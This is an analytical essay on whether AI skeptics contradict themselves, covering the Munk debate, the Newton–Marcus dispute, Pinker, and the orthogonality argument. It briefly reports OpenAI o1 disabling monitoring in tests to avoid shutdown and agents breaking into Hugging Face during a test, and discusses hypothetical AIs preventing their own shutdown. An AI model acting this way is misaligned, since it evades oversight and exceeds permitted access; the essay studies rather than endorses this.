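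Part of LeCun's case that AI will be controllable doesn't depend on slow progress. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that holds whether AI is built next year or in 2060. Slow progress would also be unnecessary if guardrails worked the first time, but LeCun expects to need trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor could no longer assume that people will trust AI systems with large tasks only after the systems have succeeded at small ones. They would keep some of their defenses. Secure power stations and well-guarded laboratories are useful against any attacker, and faster progress would improve defenders' AI as well as the AI they fear. But defenders would still have to install these improvements, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that installation is the slow part.

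Both positions also lead to a policy of wide access to AI, which would be hard to reverse. LeCun insists that AI should be open source, and on November 22, 2026, he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of hyping the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal" (NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026)). Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor favor wide access to keep a few companies from gaining too much power, but they concede that it could release an out-of-control superintelligence if they are wrong about AI.

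A plan to correct mistakes as they appear is harder to carry out with open models. A company can withdraw or change a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The AI would not be able to remove LeCun's guardrails, but anyone with a copy of the system could try. He answers that the "Good Guys' AI police" will take down the bad people's AI, which may work if the police have had years to prepare.

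## How do critics use the tension, and when is their charge fair?

When two skeptics argue on the same side, one may call powerful AI a fantasy while the other explains how people will control it. Critics can easily make this sound absurd, but whether it is depends on who made each claim and which AI they meant. A 2023 stage debate and a 2024 exchange of essays are good cases to check.

### The Munk debate

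On June 22, 2023, Munk Debates, a Toronto series, held a public debate on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it, though Mitchell rejected half of LeCun's optimism.

The blogger Karl von Wendt summarized each speaker's position in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), and Byrnes did the same more briefly in *Munk AI debate* (2023). Both sided with Bengio and Tegmark. The table combines their accounts.

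| | Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Would it be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes, with a chance of catastrophe above 10% |
| Bengio | Yes, perhaps in 5–20 years | Yes, because it could seek power and people could misuse it |
| LeCun | Yes, but LLMs won't get there and important elements are missing | No, because people will make it docile |
| Mitchell | No, AI will stay below the human level for a long time | No, because it would understand what people really want |

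Even a sympathetic listener can mistake an estimate of AI's capability for an estimate of its danger. Von Wendt at first gave Bengio's probability of catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to correct him, explaining that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Mitchell mostly attacked the first step of the argument, the claim that developers will build highly capable AI. *Munk Debate on AI*, another blogger's commentary, quotes her as saying that people can acknowledge the advances in AI "without extrapolating to unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5–20 years, but he put the risk of extinction at about the level of an asteroid strike, which Tegmark quantified as one in 100 million. According to Byrnes, Mitchell also thought that LeCun's research program would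 fail. Her reassurance to the audience therefore depended on the failure of work like LeCun's, which he expected to succeed and be safe.

Von Wendt suspected that the disagreement between Mitchell and LeCun helped their side, because Mitchell dismissed the whole subject and so made LeCun look like the moderate between her and the two worried speakers. He called this highly speculative, but he liked the tactic enough to suggest that the worried side try it by pairing Bengio with someone like Yudkowsky. *Munk Debate on AI* says it would have been better to have a second opponent who agreed with LeCun that AGI can easily be made safe and who could argue for it.

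### What the votes measured

Before the debate, 67% of the audience accepted the resolution and 33% rejected it. An unusually high 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote by email. Von Wendt first reported a result of 61% to 39%, but a reader of his post later found that the organizers had published a final tally of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as 3 points and names LeCun and Mitchell's team the winner, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives that team a gain of 4. The reader attributed the extra point to rounding.

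Munk Debates (2023) claimed in a notice that the swing meant only 3% of the audience had changed their opinion. That doesn't follow, because many people may have switched in each direction and canceled each other out. It is also possible that nobody switched. If the people who had voted yes were an eighth less likely to answer the email than those who had voted no, a 67% majority would shrink to 64% without anyone changing their mind. Von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many people replied.

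We can learn even less from the vote about the two doubts, because the ballot didn't distinguish between them. Someone who moved to "no" may have decided that superintelligence is a fantasy, or that engineers will keep it under control.

### How the debaters talked past each other

Byrnes lists five ways in which the two sides failed to engage, and most of them come from treating separate questions as one.

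LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio said people had to admit the threat in order to solve it. Byrnes compares this disagreement to how people talk about fires, which rarely spread through whole cities because fire departments and fire codes stop them. An outside observer can say that such fires aren't much of a problem in practice, but the fire chief has to think about them constantly. Byrnes considers this difference in perspective a minor source of confusion and says it doesn't apply to Mitchell, who denied any existential risk in the foreseeable future.

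The resolution mentioned no date and no method, yet all four speakers and the moderator kept arguing about how soon powerful AI would arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He was most critical of his own side on this point, because Bengio came close to conceding that people should worry only if powerful AI is less than 20 years away. By that standard, anyone who could argue that it is 25 years away would win the debate.

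Everyone on stage also moved from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it, though these are different questions. Byrnes, for example, thought the risk was very large but was weakly against the ban on large training runs that some people had proposed that year.

Mitchell made the priority objection in both her opening and closing statements, saying that even discussing extinction was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Byrnes answers that this argument assumes the resolution is false. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, the risk deserves attention even if it distracts from other serious problems. It deserves none if the chance is vanishingly small, so the audience first needs to know the probability. A reader replied that priorities still matter because public attention is limited.

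The remaining item on Byrnes's list is about tone. He thinks both sides made real arguments, but in ways that also conveyed a general mood about AI, which helps win a debate but makes it harder to find the truth.

Byrnes uses completely different arguments to try to change the minds of his opponents LeCun and Mitchell. With LeCun he would discuss only whether guardrails and humane drives would work in the AI LeCun wants to build. If they wouldn't, LeCun's promise that good people's AI will defeat bad people's AI also fails, because nobody would have a powerful AI that was good.

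He would start with capability in a discussion with Mitchell. He agrees with her that LLMs are a dead end, but he thinks nobody should be 99% sure that a development in AI is more than 30 years away. Researchers are already working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and the other abilities that critics say LLMs lack. Thirty years is also well within the foreseeable future, since people plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement.

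He would answer her claim that a superintelligence would have common sense with the usual reply that knowing human values is different from having them. Some sociopaths know that it is wrong to murder a friend and take his things, but that knowledge doesn't influence what they do.

Byrnes also rejects the standard of evidence he thinks Mitchell uses, which is a mathematical model that data have already confirmed. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, we would have no such model, but it would still be wrong to call the danger negligible.

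### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, December 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. He wrote that critics outside the industry mostly believe "AI is fake and sucks", while those who build or study AI mostly believe "AI is real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp and said he was using "AI" to mean LLMs and other generative AI.

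Most of Newton's evidence was meant to show that AI is real. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure the next year. People had used AI to detect tuberculosis from a patient's voice and to piece together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts that Marcus once used to expose earlier models' mistakes. Newton accused skeptics of focusing on what AI does worst while its developers kept improving what it does best.

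He gave less evidence of danger. Amazon's security chief had reported that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. In tests of its new model, o1, OpenAI had led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of those tests.

Newton presented Marcus as the main representative of the "fake and sucks" camp and associated him with the view that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that LLMs will soon collapse as the market for NFTs (digital collectibles) did. But Newton also wrote that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly" and expects powerful AI to arrive through some method other than LLMs. Newton's complaint became that Marcus's arguments are useful to people who do think AI is fake.

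Newton's labels cover only two of the four ways to combine a view of AI's power with a view of its danger. He left out people like LeCun, who expect AI to become very powerful and think they can make it safe. He also left out people who think AI is both overrated and dangerous, and they were the ones who wrote back.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the choice a false dichotomy. He argued that a stupid AI can be dangerous because people can use it for propaganda, and an army might let it choose targets even though it makes things up. He said that AI is real, but that LLMs are wildly overrated and already do harm. He also said he had told Newton by email, before Newton's essay came out, that AGI will come.

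Marcus expected returns from larger LLMs to diminish, but wrote that he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start work on a global treaty immediately, since treaties tend to take a decade. Someone who doubts AI's power but fears what powerful AI would do ought to reason this way. Marcus also objected to the word "comforts", writing that few skeptics are known for comforting anyone and that they criticize people such as LeCun who play down the risks.

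Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, admitted that he had probably posted some version of "AI is fake and it sucks" while laughing at a headline. But Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, said that skeptics' serious view is that generative AI is "very real and very dangerous" because it does not work as advertised. He distinguishes two ways for a new technology to fail:

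- It works as intended, but on a much larger scale, with results nobody expected.
- It doesn't work well enough, but institutions come to depend on it anyway.

Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a microphone system meant to locate gunfire for police. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported worries that it worked too well and threatened people's privacy. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found it wasted officers' time. According to Karpf, police departments had spent millions on it, failed to solve crimes with it, and harassed many Black residents because of its errors. Only the company would have lost out if the system had failed in a laboratory, before police used it.

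The writer Edward Ongweso Jr. replied to Newton's essay in his newsletter, The Tech Bubble, with *The phony comforts of useful idiots*. Marcus quotes him at length in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. Ongweso called the essay lazy and intellectually dishonest, and saw no reason to accept that all discussion of AI comes down to two groups. He also thought that asking whether AI is "real" does very little to explain why employers are adopting these products, what the quarter-trillion dollars is buying, or what harm results. Another respondent, the educator Benjamin Riley, sorted skeptics into at least nine groups (Willison, 2024).

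Newton's complaint about capability was fair, and Karpf partly granted it. Karpf wrote that, from a certain point of view, skeptics have said AI can handle text but not images, then images but not video, without ever admitting how fast it was improving. Marcus answered that newer models had learned his published examples but still made the same general kinds of error, and he listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had robustly solved. Less than two years later, he acknowledged that LLMs had solved open problems in mathematics.

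But Karpf pointed out that AI's promoters make bad predictions too. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf thinks the public should judge wrong predictions more harshly when more money and power are behind them. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to watch, but it doesn't show which predictions will come true.

### Treating a camp as one person

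The simplest way to use the tension is to combine different skeptics' claims and call the result incoherent. Mitchell and LeCun are an obvious target. Von Wendt noticed that they disagreed on many topics while Tegmark and Bengio had almost identical views, but he rightly didn't accuse Mitchell and LeCun of contradicting themselves. They were asked whether AI poses an existential threat, and two people can answer no for different reasons. At least one of them must be wrong about superintelligence, but that doesn't show that their shared answer is wrong.

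Combining skeptics' estimates can also produce a risk figure that none of them believes. The invented skeptics A and B both put the overall risk at about 1%. A critic who multiplies B's 90% chance of highly capable AI by A's 50% conditional risk can claim that skeptics' own estimates imply a 45% risk. A supporter who multiplies A's 2% chance of highly capable AI by B's 1.1% conditional risk gets about 0.02%.

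Newton did something similar, though he accused his imaginary skeptic of complacency rather than contradiction. He combined several people's claims about superintelligence, diminishing returns and bad investments into one view and attributed it to Marcus, who rejected parts of it.

### Answering one doubt with evidence against the other

Another mistake is to answer an alignment optimist with evidence that AI is getting more capable. Bengio told the Munk audience that he used to think superintelligence was far away and had changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. That is a reasonable reply to Mitchell, but LeCun had already accepted that human-level AI might come within 20 years, so Bengio's point gave him no reason to think such AI would be harder to control.

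A reader of Byrnes's post made the mistake more plainly when he wrote that "the AI optimism argument" has to show there is essentially no chance of AGI within 20 or even 50 years, because the consequences could be so enormous. This is a strong point against someone who is calm only because they think AGI is far off. But it doesn't apply to an optimist about alignment, who can accept that AGI will arrive next year and argue that the consequences will be good.

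Most of Newton's evidence has the same limitation. User numbers and better test scores are evidence against the view that AI is fake, but not against the view of an optimist like LeCun. The o1 tests do bear on whether people can control AI, although OpenAI had deliberately set up a situation that encouraged the model to misbehave, and Newton himself saw no reason to panic. He presented the tests as part of a story about rising capability, so a reader could easily miss that they concern control.

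Capability gains are relevant when someone's optimism depends on AI being weak or progress being slow. In that case, the critic should point out this dependence and explain which safeguard the new ability would defeat.

### Accusing someone of switching doubts

The most serious accusation is that the same person switches doubts when challenged, answering arguments that AI will be powerful by saying it will be safe, and arguments that it will be unsafe by saying it will never be powerful.

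Bengio came close to making this charge against LeCun. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes him as telling LeCun that, since LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". But LeCun was arguing for only one doubt, about control, and hadn't retreated to the claim that AI will be weak. Bengio objected that LeCun couldn't both deny the danger and offer a remedy for it.

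Critics also accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, which people often confuse with switching doubts. In Scott Alexander's description, which Newton quotes, a skeptic finds a simple task that an AI fails and says the task requires true intelligence. When a larger model does it, the skeptic finds a harder task. Someone who keeps doing this may be refusing to learn from the evidence, but he has held the same doubt throughout. A critic can fix this by asking him in advance which task would change his mind. If someone is switching doubts, the better question is what he would expect to happen if his first doubt turned out to be wrong.

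### A test for the charge

Two claims have to conflict before anyone can accuse a skeptic of inconsistency. If they do, the charge is damaging when four conditions hold:

1. The same person made both claims.
2. The person held both during the same period.
3. Both are about the same kind of system.
4. The person's conclusion needs both.

The second condition protects people who change their minds from the charge. A critic could quote Bengio's old remarks that superintelligence was a long way off against his warnings, but he has openly explained what changed. The third protects LeCun when he calls LLMs uncontrollable and his own future AI controllable. The fourth protects anyone arguing in the alternative.

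As a team, Mitchell and LeCun can hold different views without contradiction because they are two people. Mitchell's own claims are also consistent. She said that AI will remain below the human level for a long time, and that a superintelligence would understand what people want. The first claim is about AI in the coming decades and the second is about a machine she doesn't expect, and either would support her conclusion if true. Byrnes's point about sociopaths is a good objection to the second claim, but it shows that Mitchell's argument is weak, not that she contradicted herself.

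Bengio's challenge to LeCun meets the first three conditions but fails because their claims don't conflict. LeCun was talking about the danger that remains after engineers have done their work, and Bengio about the danger if they don't do it. But if LeCun expects AI to be safe only because people will work hard to make it safe, he can't use its safety as a reason to skip that work.

Another pair of LeCun's arguments comes closer to failing. As von Wendt reports them, LeCun said that nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe superintelligence, and that malicious people with AI would lose because the good guys would have better AI. He needed both arguments because the resolution covered accidents as well as misuse. But if some people will build AI to do harm, it is hard to be sure that nobody will build an unsafe one. LeCun could reply that criminals also want machines that obey them,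 but he would then be relying on criminals to be as careful as he is, or on the good guys' AI to deal with their accidents as well as their crimes.

Marcus meets all four conditions. He called LLMs overrated and dangerous in the same essay, and he needed both claims to argue that society should regulate AI now while researchers look for something better than LLMs. The charge still fails because the two claims are compatible. He and Karpf argue that people are harmed when they trust a system that doesn't deserve it, so overrating LLMs is part of the danger. This defense covers misuse and misplaced trust, but it wouldn't cover a claim that today's LLMs are both hopelessly limited and about to overthrow humanity, which neither Marcus nor Karpf makes.

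The charge is fair against one version of the claim that AI will cure diseases but cannot be dangerous. The same reader of Byrnes's post described someone who says his own work on AGI will revolutionize the world but denies that AGI could be correspondingly dangerous. If his reason is that AI is too limited to do much harm, he contradicts himself, because he needs AI to be powerful to justify building it and weak to justify building it without safeguards. The reader didn't name anyone who argues this way, and LeCun doesn't, because he is calm about AI on account of its design, not because he thinks it will be weak.

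Newton has some trouble with the test himself. He wrote that the "fake and sucks" crowd takes phony comfort in the idea that AI will soon disappear, but in the same essay he wrote that both crowds agree AI could go "really, really badly". He needed the first claim to accuse skeptics of complacency and the second to appeal to them as allies. He could reconcile the two by saying that some skeptics are complacent and others are afraid, but then he could no longer treat them as one crowd.

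## Are people who fear advanced AI open to the same charge?

Skeptics also accuse people who fear advanced AI of inconsistency. They say that the machine these people describe is both brilliant and stupid, and that the case for risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They also say that people who want to slow AI down are giving its makers free advertising. The first two complaints allege a contradiction but don't prove one. The third is mostly about the effects of the warnings, which could be bad even if the warnings are true.

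### Pinker's brilliant, stupid machine

In a newspaper essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker described two ways people imagine AI destroying us. In one, it wants power and takes it. In the other, it causes a disaster while single-mindedly pursuing a goal we gave it. He thinks the second scenario requires two absurd assumptions. People gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI would have to be foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would have to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

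In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker called "self-refuting" such scenarios as an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argues that the abilities to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to understand what a speaker means are intelligence itself, not extras that engineers might forget to install. In a Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), he discussed an AI that eliminates cancer by exterminating the human race, and said a natural reaction is to call such systems "artificially stupid".

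The usual reply, which Byrnes made to Mitchell, is that an AI may understand what people want without being motivated to do it. If developers build a system to reduce the number of people with cancer, it may kill everyone, because that brings the number to zero, even though it understands that they wanted the patients to live. The developers made the mistake when they chose the goal. In another of Pinker's examples, people teach an AI about happiness using pictures of smiling faces, and it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. A more intelligent AI with the same goal would just make the faces faster.

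Pinker supplies the main premise of this reply. He answers the fear that AI will want to dominate us by arguing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. But then being smart is also different from wanting people to stay alive. His statements would be consistent if balancing goals were part of intelligence and having them were not, but an AI can only balance the goals it has. If it wants to cure cancer and also wants people to live, it will look for a treatment that does both, but if it only wants fewer cases of cancer, it has no other goal to balance against that one.

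In the Quillette interview, he partly concedes the point. He accepts that a single neural network trained to achieve one goal might be stupid in this way, and he describes this as the style of deep learning, which he calls a fad. He thinks hybrid systems with explicit goals and limits that people can inspect are more plausible. That may be a good reason to prefer hybrids, but the scenario is not self-refuting if it could happen with one kind of AI, and deep learning is the kind that leading developers use.

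Pinker's objection works better against the fear that an LLM would follow requests too literally. LLMs take instructions in ordinary language, and models since GPT-4 have usually done what people meant. Anyone who still expects one to flood the town has to explain what training made it pursue that would lead it to ignore the obvious meaning of the request.

Pinker's complaint about foolish developers doesn't expose a contradiction either, because building a machine and predicting its behavior are different skills. He has evidence that people take care, since deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. But engineers learned much of what they know about safety from accidents that left people alive to study them, as with the airplanes in LeCun's comparison. Testing can also go wrong, as in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging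 Face during a test. Yudkowsky would agree with Pinker's advice about a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off, which is "Don't build one."

Pinker also doubts that the machine will be brilliant. He argues that no system can work out a cure for cancer from first principles, because knowledge comes from experiments, which can go only as fast as the world allows. Marriott (2025) reported in *Steven Pinker* that, as of October 2025, Pinker was still skeptical of the wilder predictions about white-collar work. He can consistently doubt that a machine will be brilliant and claim that a brilliant one would have good goals, but the doubt doesn't support the claim.

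### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more precise accusation. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

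They call premise 1 the singularity claim. Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it after the axes of a graph, where you can't work out a point's position along one axis from its position along the other.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in one sense of "intelligence", but that the two senses differ. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, because a superintelligence is meant to surpass people in nearly every domain. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

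The obvious fix is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop. A superintelligence should be better at such reflection, so it is no longer clear that it could have just any goal.

Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon consider this ability to widen the frame a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who decides which battles matter.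 They ask why an AI that can think like the general wouldn't also question its own goals.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo called AlphaGo+++. On the standard account, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. It seems arbitrary to them that the same system apparently can't have the idea that stabbing someone hurts them and is best avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

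They don't conclude that AI is safe. They say that highly capable instrumental AI could still do great damage, that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, and that the stakes justify further work.

### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, answered within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because an AI can do all its thinking, including its thinking about goals, in service of the goal it already has.

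He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching would usually result in fewer, so it keeps its goal.

The same reasoning can occasionally lead the paperclip maker to change its goal. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker compares the totals and rewrites its goal. Häggström therefore accepts that a superintelligence could revise its goals, but he expects this to happen rarely, if ever, outside special situations like this one.

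He explains what AlphaGo+++ can and can't think by distinguishing between considering a claim and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject the claim because it is false. It could also consider whether killing all humans is bad if doing so wouldn't change the number of games won. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the answer is no. If "bad" means "reduces pleasure or increases suffering", the AI can agree that the killing would be bad and still go ahead, because it cares only about Go. This also answers Pinker, since the AI has fully understood the moral point.

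One of the two philosophers posted their paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, and asked for criticism. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a commenter asks readers to see things as the Go machine would by imagining they know for certain that the people around them are unconscious characters in a simulation. The real human race is in secret prisons, and everyone will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe the opponent, make sure nobody could switch you off, and dismiss talk of honorable play, though you could still reason about ethics as well as ever. The commenter adds that a machine built to care only about Go wouldn't need any of these beliefs to act this way.

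Another commenter mentions Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a Buddhist seeking nirvana. Both have general intelligence, yet they pursue very different goals over long periods. Human examples also support the view that an intelligent machine might abandon its goal, because people sometimes abandon theirs after thinking about them. But people have many desires, and can give up one goal because they care more about something else. It is unclear what would lead a machine with a single goal to give it up.

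Häggström admits that his reply has a gap. A superintelligent paperclip maker might abandon its goal if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because all three parts have to be true. He doubts that they are, but he concedes that his defense of stable goals is partly circular because it assumes the combination is false.

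Uncertainty about this should lower an estimate of the risk without eliminating it. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, and who gives the Tall Order a 30% chance, should lower their estimate to 7% if objective morality protects humans. But it might not protect us. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that, under the true morality, only the total amount of pleasure matters. A superintelligence that acted on that morality would have reason to replace us with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

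The standard argument is consistent if it is read as describing an AI that is flexible about means and fixed about ends. Müller and Cannon show that this reading relies on a disputed assumption, that a very intelligent agent can think about its final goal and still keep it. This makes the argument less certain, but not contradictory.

The paper also attributes a stronger premise to worried people than many of them accept. It says superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control, but a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that most of them would say it *could* be. One of the philosophers called this important and accepted that the argument might then take a different form.

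People who fear advanced AI can also confuse what could happen with what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a "switcheroo" in which people defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together in principle, then overstate the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who does it. The modest claim is enough to rebut the view that a brilliant machine must be kind, but it doesn't show how likely an unkind one is. We need evidence about the goals that training produces to estimate that.

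### Do the warnings make the danger worse?

In his "own goal" essay from early 2026, Marcus argues that people who said AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says they gave LLM companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and encouraged the White House to think LLMs were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. As Marcus tells it, Dario Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in the loop, and Hegseth then got a weaker contract from OpenAI. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war, causing thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths, and that nobody will listen when true AGI arrives.

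He also claims that the forecasts were wrong. The two claims need separate evidence, because even a true warning can backfire. If someone shouts "fire" in a crowded theater, people may get crushed at the exits whether or not there is a fire.

| Claim | If it is true, are the warnings false? |
|---|---|
| The warnings sped up the race | No |
| AI companies profit from the warnings | No |
| Some speakers don't believe their own warnings | No, but their word should count for less |
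| AGI is not near | Forecasts that it is near are false, but claims about what AGI would do are unaffected |

Pinker makes the same distinction in his newspaper essay. He argues that false alarms can be catastrophic, citing the nuclear arms race that followed fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also worries that people who think humanity is doomed will stop trying to save it. But he grants that people's emotions are "irrelevant if the risks are real". His historical examples show the harm false alarms can do, so they count against AI warnings only if we already have reason to think those warnings are false.

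There is little evidence that the warnings sped up the race. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and increased the fear. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about these risks.) Their answer doesn't fully cover Marcus's charge, which is also about governments and events after their paper appeared in January 2025. But Marcus offers no direct evidence that warnings influenced Hegseth, and says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason. A government could also want AI because of what it has seen the systems do or what the companies selling them have promised.

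If Marcus is right about the effects, the people he criticizes chose a bad way to act on their belief that AGI was near and dangerous, but they didn't contradict themselves. Evidence that their campaign had backfired would be a reason to change the campaign, perhaps by asking for specific rules and saying less about how powerful AI will soon become, but not to change their estimate of the danger. Silence has a drawback too, since governments are unlikely to regulate a danger that nobody has told them about.

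### Who benefits from belief in superintelligence?

In the newsletter essay *AI Doomer Doublethink* (2026), the skeptic Internet of Bugs accepts the case for doom for the sake of argument and asks what follows. Humans couldn't stop a hostile superintelligence. They also couldn't enforce a worldwide ban on building one, because a secret AI project doesn't give off radiation as a nuclear test does. On this reasoning, the only defense would be another superintelligence, so "our side" must build one first and deal with AI's present harms later, which makes heroes of the companies causing those harms.

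This reasoning is a problem for worried people only if its last steps follow from their beliefs, and for the most worried they don't. A race to build a defensive superintelligence makes sense only if the winner can control it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the winner could, so they don't see winning the race as a defense. They still have to explain how a ban could be enforced.

The charge has more force against people who warn about superintelligence while helping to build it. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers, and that she sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Someone who keeps working on a product that he says might kill everyone owes the public an explanation. The obvious explanation is that others will build it anyway and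 take less care.

That explanation is consistent, but whether it justifies joining the race depends on the probabilities. Suppose an AI built by a careless company has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one built by a careful company has a 30% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 40% to 35%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry, and hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk rises to 45%. A person who joins without considering how much the race will speed up may therefore increase the risk he wants to reduce.

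Not everyone who gives these warnings has a product to sell. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction alongside technology executives.

Some of the AI industry's harshest critics also think that exposing hype achieves too little. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* (2025), Blix and Glimmer note that critics call AI a bubble or a con and dismiss warnings of doom as advertising. The two agree that there is plenty of hype, but argue that removing it would solve hardly any of the problems. A mediocre AI tool can still push down wages, for example, just as cheap furniture took over much of its market despite being worse than what it replaced. By the same reasoning, proving that warnings of doom are good advertising would not establish what AI will do.

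Some people who fear advanced AI also dispute the hype about it. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, disputes the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, which the program describes as a possible excuse for a dangerous race. A skeptic might ask how AI could be too limited to cure cancer but still able to destroy humanity. Both could be true if the obstacles are different. If cures are slow because experiments take time, as Pinker argues, that would delay an AI that had to invent new biology before it could take over, but it wouldn't much delay one that broke into computer networks or persuaded people to help it. Anyone who uses slow experiments to argue against a quick cure therefore has to give up doom scenarios that depend on equally quick discoveries.

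## Do the two doubts go together among experts and forecasters?

The skeptics quoted so far are well known because they argue in public, and other experts may combine the two doubts differently. A forecasting project, some surveys and an analysis of several hundred podcast interviews offer some evidence. Whether the two doubts go together depends a good deal on how each study defines powerful AI.

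### Forecasters who expect powerful AI but not catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave it a 0.38% chance. The organizers rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

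The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

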